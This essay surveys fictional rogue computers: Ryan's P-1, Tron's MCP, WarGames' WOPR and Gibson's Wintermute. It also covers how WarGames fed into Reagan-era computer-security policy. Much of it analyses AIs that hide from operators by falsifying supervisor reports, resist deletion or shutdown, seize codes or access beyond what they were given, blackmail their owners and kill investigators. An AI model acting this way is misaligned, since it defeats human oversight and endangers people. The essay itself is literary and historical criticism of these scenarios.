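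Ryan makes one obstacle smaller by having every computer in the book belong to the same IBM family, most of whose models could run one another's machine code. But owners still had different versions of IBM's software and different passwords, so The System would have had a lot to learn at each site. Learning by trial and error means failing often. Byrd mentions Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which became a strong player only after thousands of games. Thousands of failed break-ins, unlike lost checkers games, would give somebody a reason to investigate.

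Something similar to The System's first day happened on an IBM network ten years after the novel. *Computer Viruses* (Denning, 1988) describes a Christmas message that reached the American part of Bitnet from West Germany in December 1987. It contained a program that drew a Christmas tree and sent copies of itself to everyone on the user's mailing list. The copies multiplied so fast that they clogged the network, and operators shut the network down until they had removed every copy. The System's second goal matters so much because a program that spreads as fast as it can is hard to miss.

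### Hiding inside the supervisor

An operator has to rely on a computer's supervisor to find out what the machine is doing. The System controls what the supervisor reports on the computers it has taken over. It can falsify how much storage and processing time each job uses, and can even disable the machine's blinking lights, according to Palo Alto Networks.

P-1 also limits how much storage it takes. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) quotes a passage in which P-1 finds a site with 48 megabytes of storage and takes 18 without slowing anything down. This works only because the site has storage to spare. If the owners used all 48 megabytes, P-1 would have to retreat or reveal itself.

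Ryan's other figures are less careful. In the last status report Burgess receives, the program has 114 systems and about 266,000 kilobytes, or 2.3 megabytes per system. Elsewhere a character says that a big mainframe, though not the biggest made, has just under three megabytes in all. Unless most of the first 114 sites were unusually large, the program would have left their owners very little. By the time of the reunion the average falls to 0.29 megabytes, which would be much easier to hide.

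P-1's name is also part of its disguise. 3OHA says that "P-1" was the label of the area of memory where Burgess kept his program, and that he made it cryptic to avoid suspicion. Kirkus Reviews and Byrd both say it means "Privileged One". These accounts are compatible, because P-1 stands for "Privileged One" but the abbreviation would tell a passing operator nothing. "Privileged" was the technical word for instructions that only the supervisor may carry out, so the full name suits a program that wants to be the supervisor.

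Telephone bills are harder to falsify than usage reports because they come from outside the computer. Palo Alto Networks says that P-1 gets into the banks' systems and hides the cost of its calls there. In *Fiction->History*, Sheldon (2015), who knew one mainframe operating system well when the book came out, found this the least believable part of the book. Sheldon objected that the plot needed armies of administrators who never cross-checked anything and "mindlessly approved bills for payment".

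Sheldon has a good point. Denning describes a program that copied itself into other programs at the Hebrew University in 1987, until a student, Yuval Rakavy, noticed that some of them were getting longer for no reason. P-1 would have to escape the notice of many people like Rakavy. If people noticed something odd at just one site in a thousand each year, there would still be about 20 discoveries a year across 20,195 sites. P-1's best defense is to withdraw from a computer when it thinks somebody suspects it, so an operator who came back with a colleague would find nothing wrong.

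### The order to delete itself

Burgess grows uneasy about how fast his program is spreading and loads a routine to destroy it. When the program stops responding, he assumes it is gone and gets on with his life.

The silence could mean that the program was dead or that it had stopped responding to him. He could check only with a command that told The System to report on itself, so he was relying on the program to reveal whether it still existed. He could have disconnected one of the 114 computers, restarted it from clean tapes and compared its free storage with what it had reported before. But he would have had to explain the request to the computer's owner, and Kirkus Reviews says he wanted to scuttle the program before anyone noticed his part in it.

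P-1 later tells Burgess that looking for storage and avoiding detection were enough like hunger and fear to start its mind. That may explain why it wants to live, but its design gives a simpler reason for ignoring the order. The System keeps routines that help it acquire storage and replaces those that don't. A routine that erases the whole program is the worst by that standard, so a program free to rewrite itself would eventually discard it, even without a fear of death. Survival is an instrumental goal here, because a deleted program can't acquire anything.

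A routine that erased 113 of the 114 copies would have achieved little, because the last copy could have replaced the others in a day at the rate Kirkus Reviews gives. Rakavy wrote a program that found and erased the copies at the Hebrew University, but he could not be completely sure that he had got them all.

### Why P-1 comes back

Over the next two years, P-1 starts a file of its past decisions so that it can learn from them. The file grows to 115 megabytes and needs two dozen computers to hold it. P-1 is now a distributed program as well as a self-copying one, and it speaks as a single entity.

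Ryan gives little attention to how P-1 would remain a single program. Thousands of copies that each rewrite themselves will soon be thousands of different programs, unless they keep exchanging their changes. If P-1's parts communicated as the PARC worm's segments did, with each sending updates to all the others, 20,195 of them would need about 408 million messages for one round. A more efficient arrangement would need far fewer, but P-1's thinking would still depend on telephone lines.

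P-1 finds the name Gregory Burgess in comments in program code and tracks him down. He is working as a programmer when his employer's mainframe stops everything else and types "Call Gregory". He learns that P-1 has read Shakespeare and the daily newspapers through publishers' typesetting computers. To show off its control, P-1 switches the machine off and then back on, which it says is the difficult part.

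P-1 needs Burgess because it can steal storage but can't build any. A scientist named Wilfred Hundley is developing a very fast memory that works at extremely low temperatures. P-1 wants enough of it to run in one place, so that it no longer has to keep up the daily work of thousands of mainframes as cover. Using its access to the banks, it pays for Burgess and his wife, Linda, to set up a company and hire Hundley. HARLIE had to persuade a board of directors to get the machine he wanted, but P-1 can fund the work itself.

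P-1's main protection is that it is spread over 20,000 computers, so nobody can destroy it by attacking one place. The plan to move it into a single excellent computer would let it think faster, but its enemies would then know where to attack it.

P-1 is also interested in Pi-Delta, a secret military computer center in West Virginia that can keep itself running for long periods. It tries to get in through two machines it controls that seem to have links to the center. Pi-Delta is the first place P-1 attacks where people are looking hard for intruders, and the staff notice it almost at once. This lends some support to Sheldon's complaint about everyone else.

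A Navy investigator named Burke works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Burgess. Under threat of prison, Burgess and Hundley persuade P-1 to work for the military as Pi-Delta's security monitor. P-1 compiles personality profiles of the people it deals with and concludes that Burke is dangerous. While Burke is on a plane, P-1 alters a flight controller's screen, so the controller gives the wrong instructions and the plane crashes. To kill people, Colossus needed the missiles its makers had given it, whereas P-1 can do it by altering a display that an honest person trusts.

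The military decides to destroy P-1. It tries to get out over the center's microwave links, but the soldiers wreck the antennas, trapping it in an isolated computer. P-1 has planted explosives around the building and uses them against the assault until Burgess and the others persuade it to save lives by letting the soldiers in. The soldiers start laying their own charges and kill Burgess when he tries to stop them. P-1 then sets off the rest of its explosives and destroys the building.

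Months later, Linda types P-1's name on a terminal at Waterloo. As she turns to go, the terminal prints "cool it" in Pig Latin.

Ryan doesn't explain how P-1 survives, but a program that only moved between machines without leaving copies would have died in West Virginia, so at least one copy must have been somewhere else. It is unclear whether that copy remembers everything the P-1 at Pi-Delta knew, including Burgess's death. Like Burgess in 1974, P-1's enemies wrongly assumed it was dead because it had gone silent.

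### A mind that depends on spreading

Earlier writers had invented most of P-1's abilities separately. Benford's VIRUS and Brunner's tapeworm spread without having minds, and the intelligent Colossus and HARLIE stayed in their own machines. P-1 learns, copies itself, hides and wants to survive, and each ability depends on the others. It hides to keep its storage, and it becomes intelligent only because it has so much. It would have had to be stopped in the first few days, before it became intelligent.

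Nobody in the novel intends P-1 to value its own existence. Byrd compares the novel with James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), in which scientists worry that a more intelligent computer network might start to protect itself. To test this, they build one on a space station, deliberately give it a survival instinct and attack it. They nearly lose control of it even though they planned the experiment, whereas Burgess starts the same process by accident and then stops watching.

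### What computer people thought of it

Byrd thought that Hogan understood artificial intelligence and that Ryan either didn't or wasn't concerned about it. He wrote that the matchbox method works for tic-tac-toe and little else, and that no one in 1981 could write a program that understood English as well as a third grader. He estimated that P-1 had about 250 times the computing power of the largest machine of the time, but argued that this would hardly help. A chess program that examined every possible game would face some 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities, far too many for 250 times the power to matter. P-1 could look up every word in the *New York Times* and still understand none of it. Byrd suggested that Ryan could have made the story more plausible by setting it in the 1990s and making Burgess a genius.

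Byrd's *BYTE* review was right about the computers of the 1970s, but its broader argument has held up poorly. Chess programs became the best players in the world without examining every possible game. Language models now learn fluent English mainly by processing huge amounts of text. That is closer to Ryan's account of P-1 among the publishers' computers than to anything Byrd thought possible, although these models needed far more computing power than P-1 had, and people who knew what they were trying to build.

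Sheldon had the opposite reaction to Byrd's. In 1977 he accepted the novel's networking but objected to its treatment of security, because he had assumed that the system he knew would keep such a program out. Denning's article suggests that he was too confident. Denning writes that hardware that confines each program to its own memory slows a virus but doesn't stop it, because the virus can still reach any program its user is allowed to change.

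Later readers in computer security have been more impressed. Palo Alto Networks finds early versions of several present-day techniques in the book, including networks with no central machine and intrusions that stay hidden for years and erase their traces. It also says Ryan fictionalized the true story of Creeper, but gives no evidence for this.

The novel's influence is hard to establish. In Rosenberger and White's *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?*, the consultant Rob Rosenberger says that Ryan's and Brunner's books helped promote the idea of a replicating program. That is plausible, and at least Shoch and Hupp knew Ryan's book, but Rosenberger names no one who took an idea from it.

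Canadian television adapted the novel as *Hide and Seek* (1984), a 56-minute film that makes Burgess a Toronto high school student nicknamed "Hacker". His program gets into the computer of a nuclear power plant, by accident according to TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)*. B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* (2021) says the program plans to use the plant as a weapon to subjugate humanity, a much larger aim than survival. The same review defends the film against viewers who call it a copy of *WarGames*, since Ryan's novel came first, but attributes the film's production to the success of *WarGames*.

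## What did Tron and WarGames show, and how did Washington respond?

Before Canadian television filmed Ryan's novel, American studios had released two films in which a computer threatens the military or the world. In Disney's *Tron* (1982), a program plans to take over the Pentagon. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager asks a missile-control computer to play a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* and asked his top general whether it could happen. Fifteen months later he signed a national policy on computer security, though the film's influence on the policy is less certain than most retellings suggest.

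### The Master Control Program

The villain of *Tron*, the Master Control Program (MCP), began as a chess program. Walter Gibbs, a founder of the computer company ENCOM, wrote it, and an executive, Ed Dillinger, later modified it. By the time of the film, it runs the company's mainframe and has become conscious and hungry for power. It adds to its abilities by seizing and absorbing programs that belong to private people, companies and the government. Christie's article *TRON*, published in the magazine *Softline* in May 1982, credits it with "a knack for patching into others' computers", including the Pentagon's.

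Unlike P-1, which copies itself onto other people's computers, the MCP stays at ENCOM and brings other people's programs there. This makes it more powerful but leaves it without a backup, so the heroes only have to destroy it in one place.

Dillinger should be able to stop the MCP, but he owes his position to several video games that he stole from a programmer, Kevin Flynn, whom he then fired. The MCP knows about the theft and keeps Flynn from breaking in to get the evidence. When it reveals that it plans to take over the Pentagon and the Kremlin, Dillinger tries to stop it, and the MCP blackmails him, according to the Disney Wiki. He could have confessed and warned everyone, so the threat works only because he cares more about his job than about the Pentagon.

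Flynn's friend Alan Bradley has a better idea, a separate program called Tron that would monitor the MCP. But the MCP, as TCM puts it, "is not interested in having its activities overseen". A laser turns Flynn into data and puts him inside the computer, where programs look like people and the MCP makes them fight as gladiators. He helps Tron destroy the MCP. The events inside the computer don't resemble real computing, but Bradley's idea of an independent monitor is sound, and the operators in Ryan's novel lacked one.

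### A wrong number

*WarGames* opens with a surprise drill in which many Air Force officers, who think the attack is real, refuse to turn the keys that launch their missiles. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, proposes replacing them with a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response). General Beringer objects but is overruled. According to IMDb, WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, programmed it to keep learning by playing simulated wars. The President would still give the order to fire, so the government gives up less control than it did to Colossus, but nobody in the silos could refuse to carry it out.

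In WarGames, David Lightman, a high school student, wants to play a company's new video games before they go on sale. He has his home computer telephone one number after another in the company's town, looking for its machine. Hackers called this "demon-dialing". The software let each number ring twice and recorded whether a modem answered. At about twenty seconds a call, trying the 10,000 numbers of one telephone exchange would take a little over two days, and trying the eight million or so possible numbers in an area code would take five years. David's program only lists the computers it finds, unlike Benford's VIRUS.

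One of the computers on David's list offers games that range from chess to "Global Thermonuclear War". We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) recounts how two local computer experts tell him about backdoors, private passwords that a designer leaves in a system. David guesses that Falken used the name of his dead son, Joshua. He gets in, chooses the war game and plays the Soviet side.

NORAD's screens show incoming Soviet missiles. The staff discover that the attack is a simulation, and David hangs up, but WOPR hasn't finished the game and calls him back. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it asks what the difference is. It keeps showing the staff nonexistent Soviet forces until they are close to retaliating, then searches for the launch codes to fire the American missiles itself.

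WOPR never leaves NORAD or copies itself, and it isn't hostile to the staff. Falken built it to win war games, and it is trying to win the one David started. It hunts for codes that nobody gave it because it needs them to finish the game, which makes getting them an instrumental goal, though the search and its shutting the staff out would look like rebellion to anyone in the room. It stops as soon as it sees no way to win. The danger comes from an outsider who gets in by mistake and from engineers who connected a game-playing program to real screens and missiles, since the same game would have been harmless without those connections.

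### The tapeworm and tic-tac-toe

Beringer wants to unplug WOPR, but McKittrick tells him that the computers in the silos would register this as the destruction of NORAD and launch the missiles. In a mailing-list discussion of Brunner's novel, Dan C. (2019) recalls that somebody also suggests sending a "tapeworm" into the system and that the staff judge it too risky, though he was writing from memory and the exact words are uncertain. The objection makes sense because a tapeworm that crashed WOPR would have the same result as unplugging it. The line doesn't show that the screenwriters had read Brunner, since they could have got the idea from Shoch and Hupp's paper on worms, published the year before.

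David then gets WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR goes on to run through its plans for nuclear war, and each one ends with "WINNER: NONE". It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and gives up control of the missiles.

Tic-tac-toe can teach only part of this. Neither side can force a win, but a draw does no harm and the players can start again, whereas a nuclear war ruins both sides. WOPR has to simulate the wars to learn that, and it has to count a war that ruins both sides as one it hasn't won. If Falken had awarded victory to whichever side lost fewer people, many of the simulated wars would have had a winner, and WOPR might have launched. According to the SF Encyclopedia, some holes in the plot may show only at a second viewing. One is surely that WOPR has simulated wars for years without noticing how they end.

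### Where the screenwriters got their facts

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, wondered whether a military computer would be open to public telephone lines. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reports that they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD, told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends. This made the film's break-in plausible, though it didn't mean that a caller could fire missiles, which officers launched by turning keys.

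The film's confusion of a simulation with an attack also had a real precedent. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* repeats Lasker's story that Parkes was losing faith in the plot when they heard a television report of a false alarm. The United States had believed it was under nuclear attack because somebody had left a simulation tape in a machine.

The two writers also toured NORAD, where they met its commander, General James Hartinger, the model for Beringer. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker remembers Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept trying to take humans out of the loop to speed things up. Hartinger loved the film's message that humans should stay in the loop.

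### "Could something like this really happen?"

Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he arranged through Nancy Reagan for WarGames to be shown at Camp David, the presidential retreat. President Reagan watched it on Saturday, June 4, 1983, the day after it opened.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from the journalist Fred Kaplan. On Wednesday, June 8, Reagan met senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear weapons and arms talks. According to Kaplan's 2016 history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*, the President put down his notes, told them the plot of *WarGames* and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

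Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham could answer quickly because he knew how deeply the NSA had penetrated Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed other countries could do the same to the United States. Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

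The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warns that computers and communications are "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". It says that foreign nations already use the technology for this extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could too. It put the director of the NSA in charge of protecting the government's systems, with power to approve standards and equipment, and made the holder of Latham's post chairman of the committee that would work out the details.

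Under the signed text, the government would "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, and the NSA could not monitor any department's systems without informing the department's head. That is narrower than Kaplan's account of Latham's language, which he writes would have put every computer in America, including business and personal ones, under the NSA's watch. An undated White House draft had given the government a more active role in finding private systems that needed protection, so someone seems to have toned down the text.

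People outside the intelligence agencies still had reason to worry, because the steering group set up under NSDD-145 approved a *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* and other automated systems. The policy applied a spy agency's security rules to information that wasn't secret.

### What Congress did

Congress had started on computer crime more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a subcommittee hearing held on September 23, 1982.

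Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from *WarGames* at later hearings and that the film was even described as a realistic picture of the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also mentions the clips, but Bankston wrote that essay, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

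A different House subcommittee held hearings on computer security in September and October 1983, and its conclusions did not match the film well. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) criticized the media for concentrating on hackers when the greatest threat came from people authorized to use the computers. It recommended better vetting and training for federal workers, a national commission, and national policies. NSDD-145 followed five months later. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, judged the directive consistent with the general direction of those recommendations.

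Legislation on computer crime proceeded separately. *Computer Crime Legislation* (Roberts, 1984), an April 1984 White House memo by the future Chief Justice John Roberts, discusses the Justice Department's request to speed up approval of its own bill because Congressman William Hughes was planning to move one through Congress. The House passed Hughes's bill in July, and Reagan signed parts of it into law in October 1984 as part of a larger crime act. The new law made it a felony, among other things, to obtain classified information by accessing a computer without permission. Congress added further offenses in October 1986 when it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) describes the act's purpose as providing additional penalties for fraud and related activities involving access to computers.

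These laws were aimed at people like David. They had nothing to say about a decision like McKittrick's to connect WOPR to the missiles.

Congress also took back much of what NSDD-145 had given the NSA. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving an agency that spied on foreigners any role in Americans' daily lives. In response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified federal systems. According to Kalat's *Nervous System*, the act left the NSA in control of military computers only. The argument was mostly about who should be in charge. GAO told Congress in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose.

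### How much did the film cause?

The beginning of Kaplan's story is fairly well supported. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room at Camp David, confirms the screening and, like Kaplan, says Reagan later brought the film up with members of Congress. The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) confirm that the meeting took place on June 8, list Vessey among the participants and name sixteen members of Congress who came. The planned subjects were an economic summit and arms talks, and briefing papers can't show whether Reagan departed from the plan to talk about a film. The only source for Vessey's reply is Kaplan's account, which he based on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

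The evidence linking Vessey's reply to NSDD-145 is weaker. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated September 7, 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's November 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than three months after Reagan's question, to look at a draft that the NSA had prepared. The note doesn't mention the film. On this evidence, NSDD-145 began as a revision of an existing policy, and the NSA, which stood to gain from it, wrote the first version.

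But the same note gives Kaplan's account some support. It says that the draft significantly expanded the old policy by including computers, and that the NSA's role was already controversial. One would expect officials to add computers if the President had just asked whether somebody could break into them. But they might also have been responding to real break-ins. That summer, newspapers reported widely on the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

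Officials had also known about the problem for years. Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest, and the Pentagon had ordered the NSA to set up a Computer Security Center around the end of Carter's presidency. Ware, who sat on an NSA advisory board and advised the film's screenwriters, was a friend of Latham's and had given him the same warning. Reagan's question about the film went to Latham. The film gave the government no new information, but it prompted the President to ask. It probably brought the policy forward and gave it a powerful sponsor, though the evidence doesn't show that there would have been no such policy without it.

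It isn't clear that Reagan was asking about hackers. "Could something like this really happen?" could equally refer to a computer that starts a war. Kaplan supplies the narrower meaning by adding, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" Weinberg remembers Nancy Reagan asking much the same question as her husband's as soon as the film ended, and he took her to mean a malfunction that nearly leads to nuclear disaster. In The Washington Times (2018), he summarizes the plot as an Air Force computer that "goes haywire" and calls *WarGames* the only film he knew to affect Reagan's thinking in office. He told MEL Magazine that it strengthened Reagan's commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons, but he insists that Reagan had formed his views on them long before.

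Vessey answered the question about hackers, and the government's response followed from that answer. NSDD-145 defines security as protection against interception, unauthorized access and similar spying. It doesn't address a computer that pursues the wrong goal without being hacked, or whether a computer should be able to launch missiles, which people continued to debate in connection with Skynet and real nuclear command. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David Lightman, believes WarGames led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He offers no evidence for this, and NSDD-145 required neither change.

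## How does Wintermute escape its legal and built-in limits?

NSDD-145 dealt with people who break into computers, but in Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) governments also police the computers themselves. The law forbids an artificial intelligence (AI) from making itself smarter, and an AI called Wintermute gets around this by using people. HARLIE relied mainly on talking, while Wintermute also pays, poisons and kills. The novel won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, according to EBSCO's *Neuromancer by William Gibson*. Blatchford (2005), in *An Analysis of Selected "Cyberpunk" Works by William Gibson*, calls it the harbinger of cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction about networks, powerful companies and people on the edge of the law.

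### A citizen with an owner

Wintermute belongs to Tessier-Ashpool S.A., a secretive family company that owns most of Freeside, a resort in orbit. The family lives at one end of the resort in the Villa Straylight, where most of its members are frozen at any given time. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the company owns its original software and its mainframe in Berne. As Taciuch puts it in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, the AI owns its thoughts but not its "body". The Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, finds this arrangement very funny.

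The law also limits how smart an AI may be. The Turing Registry, named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, keeps a record of AIs and has its own police. Some AIs are no smarter than dogs. The smartest, which are mostly military, are as smart as the registry allows. According to the Flatline, the Turing Police will wipe any AI that starts "figuring out ways to make itself smarter", and every AI has an "electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Gibson doesn't describe this device, but it probably works like the "pulse weapon" the police plan to use to erase the Flatline.

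Wintermute is also only half of a design. Marie-France Tessier, one of the company's founders, commissioned two AIs. Wintermute makes decisions and acts on the outside world, while Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro, has a personality of its own and can preserve the minds of the dead. Wintermute compares itself to part of the left brain of a man whose lobes have been severed. Its hardware keeps it from joining Neuromancer until somebody speaks a password, and also prevents it from knowing that password. Even if Case, the hacker at the center of the novel, found out the word and told it, Wintermute couldn't take it in.

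Taciuch infers that the Turing Police forbade the two AIs to unite. The novel gives more emphasis to the murder of Marie-France. She wanted the AIs to make the family's decisions, and her husband, Ashpool, strangled her because he couldn't accept that. Both explanations may be right, since the law would explain the hardware that keeps the AIs apart, and the murder would explain why nobody in the family ever tried to remove it.

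### Hired hands

Wintermute begins with very little power. It can watch the villa through the security and maintenance systems, and talks to Ashpool's daughter 3Jane, who as a child thinks the voice is a ghost. About twenty years before the break-in, it sees somebody lose the key to the room where someone must speak the password. It gets an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a drawer, then kills him so nobody else will find it.

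Wintermute needs someone who can travel and do business outside the villa. Willis Corto, a colonel who survived a disastrous raid called Screaming Fist, is catatonic in a French hospital. An experimental treatment there gives patients small computers, and Wintermute reaches Corto through his. It builds him a new personality, Armitage, based on his memories of the raid. Armitage can cross borders and hire criminals, but he has no life of his own and sits staring at the wall between tasks.

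Armitage hires Molly, a bodyguard with blades under her fingernails. He also recruits Case, whose former employers damaged his nervous system so badly that he could no longer work as a hacker. A clinic in Japan repairs Case, but Armitage has it leave slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries. If Case finishes the job in time, Armitage will supply an enzyme that detaches the sacs before they open. Molly soon pays a gang to find out who is behind Armitage, so she and Case know about Wintermute well before the break-in, but Case can't safely quit because of the poison.

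The other recruits do things that Wintermute can't do over a network. Molly steals the Flatline's recording from a storage vault, because nobody can connect to it until someone takes it off the shelf. A gang provides a diversion, causing a panic in which fourteen people die. Wintermute can't override the villa's main gate but 3Jane can, so it finds Peter Riviera, a sadistic performer who makes people see whatever he imagines. 3Jane is bored and will want to meet him. To get a ship, Wintermute speaks as a mysterious voice, accompanied by matching music, and persuades the elders of Zion, a Rastafarian colony in orbit, to lend a tug and a pilot named Maelcum.

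When Wintermute talks to Case, it takes the form of people he knows, usually the Finn, a dealer in stolen software. It says these aren't masks, because it has little personality of its own and needs a model to speak through. Friesen (2007), in *The Creation and Dissolution of Binaries in William Gibson's Neuromancer*, accepts this and argues that the AIs don't impersonate people to deceive. That fits most of Wintermute's conversations with Case, but it does use a false image to deceive when Case and Maelcum reach the villa, where it gets them in by showing the man at the dock a picture of a member of the family.

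Finally, the team needs a weapon, a Chinese military program called Kuang Grade Mark Eleven. It arrives in a parcel from a company in Frankfurt. Case traces the company through a chain of owners to Tessier-Ashpool, which means a subsidiary has supplied the means to attack its own parent. Wintermute and Neuromancer generate the defenses around Tessier-Ashpool's data, so Wintermute is hiring the team to break through defenses that it helps maintain and evidently can't take down.

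Over about six hours, Kuang gradually changes its surface to match those defenses so that they don't detect it as an intruder. Gibson calls it a virus, although the team uses it to break in at one place, not to spread. *Study Materials* (Brians, 2016) mentions a real computer virus later called "Screaming Fist" and several websites called "Wintermute", both names Gibson had used.

### The arrest

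Before the break-in, three Turing agents arrest Case in his hotel room on Freeside for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". They will shoot him unless he goes with them to Geneva and testifies at Wintermute's trial. One of them, Michele, tells him that he doesn't care about his species and compares his actions to making a pact with a demon.

The agents have done good detective work. The treatment that repaired Case was so advanced that the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents and gained control of three medical research groups. That attracted attention, and Michele calls it Wintermute's first mistake. The agents lost Case's trail in America but picked it up as he left for Istanbul, where a secret policeman whom Molly had offended was happy to help. The company that had owned the Flatline's recording checked its inventory for them and found the recording missing.

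The agents never get Case off Freeside. As they lead him across a bridge, Wintermute flies a small drone aircraft into the group, killing two agents, and a gardening robot kills the third. The agents had identified the right people but tried to arrest Case where Wintermute could control the machines.

### A key, a wall and a word

Wintermute's plan then starts to go wrong, mostly because of the people in it. Armitage's personality collapses and Corto returns, convinced that he is still escaping from the raid. Wintermute gets rid of him by letting his lifeboat launch with its hatch open. Riviera changes sides purely out of perversity, boasting that no statistical profile could have predicted it, and Molly ends up a badly injured prisoner. Wintermute, which has already told Case that it prefers improvising to planning, has to send him and Maelcum in after her.

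Neuromancer opposes the merger. It traps Case's mind on a simulated beach with a copy of his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee, and offers to let him stay. He walks away from her, and Maelcum's music brings him back.

To free Wintermute, Case must drive Kuang through the defenses while someone speaks a password to a jeweled head, which is a computer terminal in a small room at the center of the villa. The room has a mechanical lock, so Wintermute also needed the brass key and someone to turn it. Only 3Jane knows the password. Molly takes her by the throat, but 3Jane seems to half enjoy it. She gives in after Case shouts that nothing in her life will ever change if she refuses. The password is three sung notes. Gibson calls it a "true name", the phrase that also gives Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* its title.

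The hardware limit stays in place until the end because Wintermute never learns the password. It only has to find a woman who knows it and people who can get her to say it.

### What does it want?

The Flatline warns Case that he will never understand an AI's motives, and corrects him for calling Wintermute "he". Wintermute compares itself to a salmon that has to swim upstream, and says it has thought about this compulsion a great deal but still doesn't know the reason for it. Case decides that Marie-France must have built it in. This is a guess, but it fits her plan for the family. If he is right, Wintermute defies its owners and the law because a designer who has been dead for decades made it that way.

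Taciuch says that Wintermute wants to go beyond its hardwired limits, but Case's guess would also explain why. P-1 and HARLIE fight to survive, whereas Wintermute tells Case that it will cease to exist once somebody speaks the word. It later softens this, saying that its parts will still exist inside something much bigger. The AI Neuromancer is more like the earlier machines, and Taciuch suggests that it resists because it doesn't want to die.

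Wintermute wants to become more than it is but can't say what for, so its drive doesn't look like the instrumental goals that AI-risk writers later discussed.

### "I'm the matrix"

After the merger, the new mind appears to Case on the wall screen of a hotel room, still with the Finn's face. It says it is now the matrix, the worldwide data network that hackers move through, and no longer Wintermute. Case asks whether it is running the world now, and whether it is God. It answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It has found another of its own kind in the Centauri star system, through radio signals that people recorded in the 1970s but could not recognize.

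It also keeps its side of the bargain. It pays everyone, makes Case's own brain produce the enzyme he needs, and alters the Turing Registry's records to remove all evidence of the crime.

Unlike P-1, which got out by copying itself onto thousands of computers, Wintermute grows by joining with Neuromancer and makes no copies of itself. The merged mind extends to the whole network, though Gibson doesn't explain how. If the new mind is the matrix, it resembles a distributed program, and destroying one mainframe would presumably no longer kill it. The copies in this novel are of people, including the Flatline and the girl on the beach. Near the end, Case sees her far off in the matrix with a copy of himself.

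In the sequels, *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), the merged mind has broken into several beings that appear to hackers as voodoo gods. The beings borrow these gods from a religion centuries older than they are, contrary to the claim in *Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs* (Reiss-Davis, 2005) that the entire voodoo religion forms around them.

### Prisoner, god or property

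In Friesen's survey of criticism on the two AIs, David Mead argues that they are protagonists because they are captives, held back by hardware and the police. Friesen develops this idea through the Rastafarians of Zion, who regard slavery as the great evil and use the name Babylon for the society responsible for it. On this reading, Tessier-Ashpool is Babylon and Wintermute is trying to escape it.

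Maelcum disagrees. He calls the whole affair "Babylon fightin' Babylon" and goes into the villa to rescue Molly. Friesen suggests that Wintermute is so desperate to be free that it will do terrible things, including killing the boy who moved the key. That may explain the murder, but it is a poor defense. A prisoner might have some right to fight his jailers, but neither the boy nor the people who died in the panic were Wintermute's jailers.

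Other critics describe the AIs in religious terms. Lance Olsen writes that Gibson casts a mystical aura around the machine, and Istvan Csicsery-Ronay calls the merged mind sacred. Friesen ends by comparing the AIs to gods because nobody can understand their motives. Wintermute and Neuromancer do stop Case's brain several times and let him come back, but the merged mind shows no wish to rule anyone or be worshipped. The essay *Response* describes it as "infinitely resigned when it comes to Earth", which fits its last conversation with Case better than the comparison to gods does.

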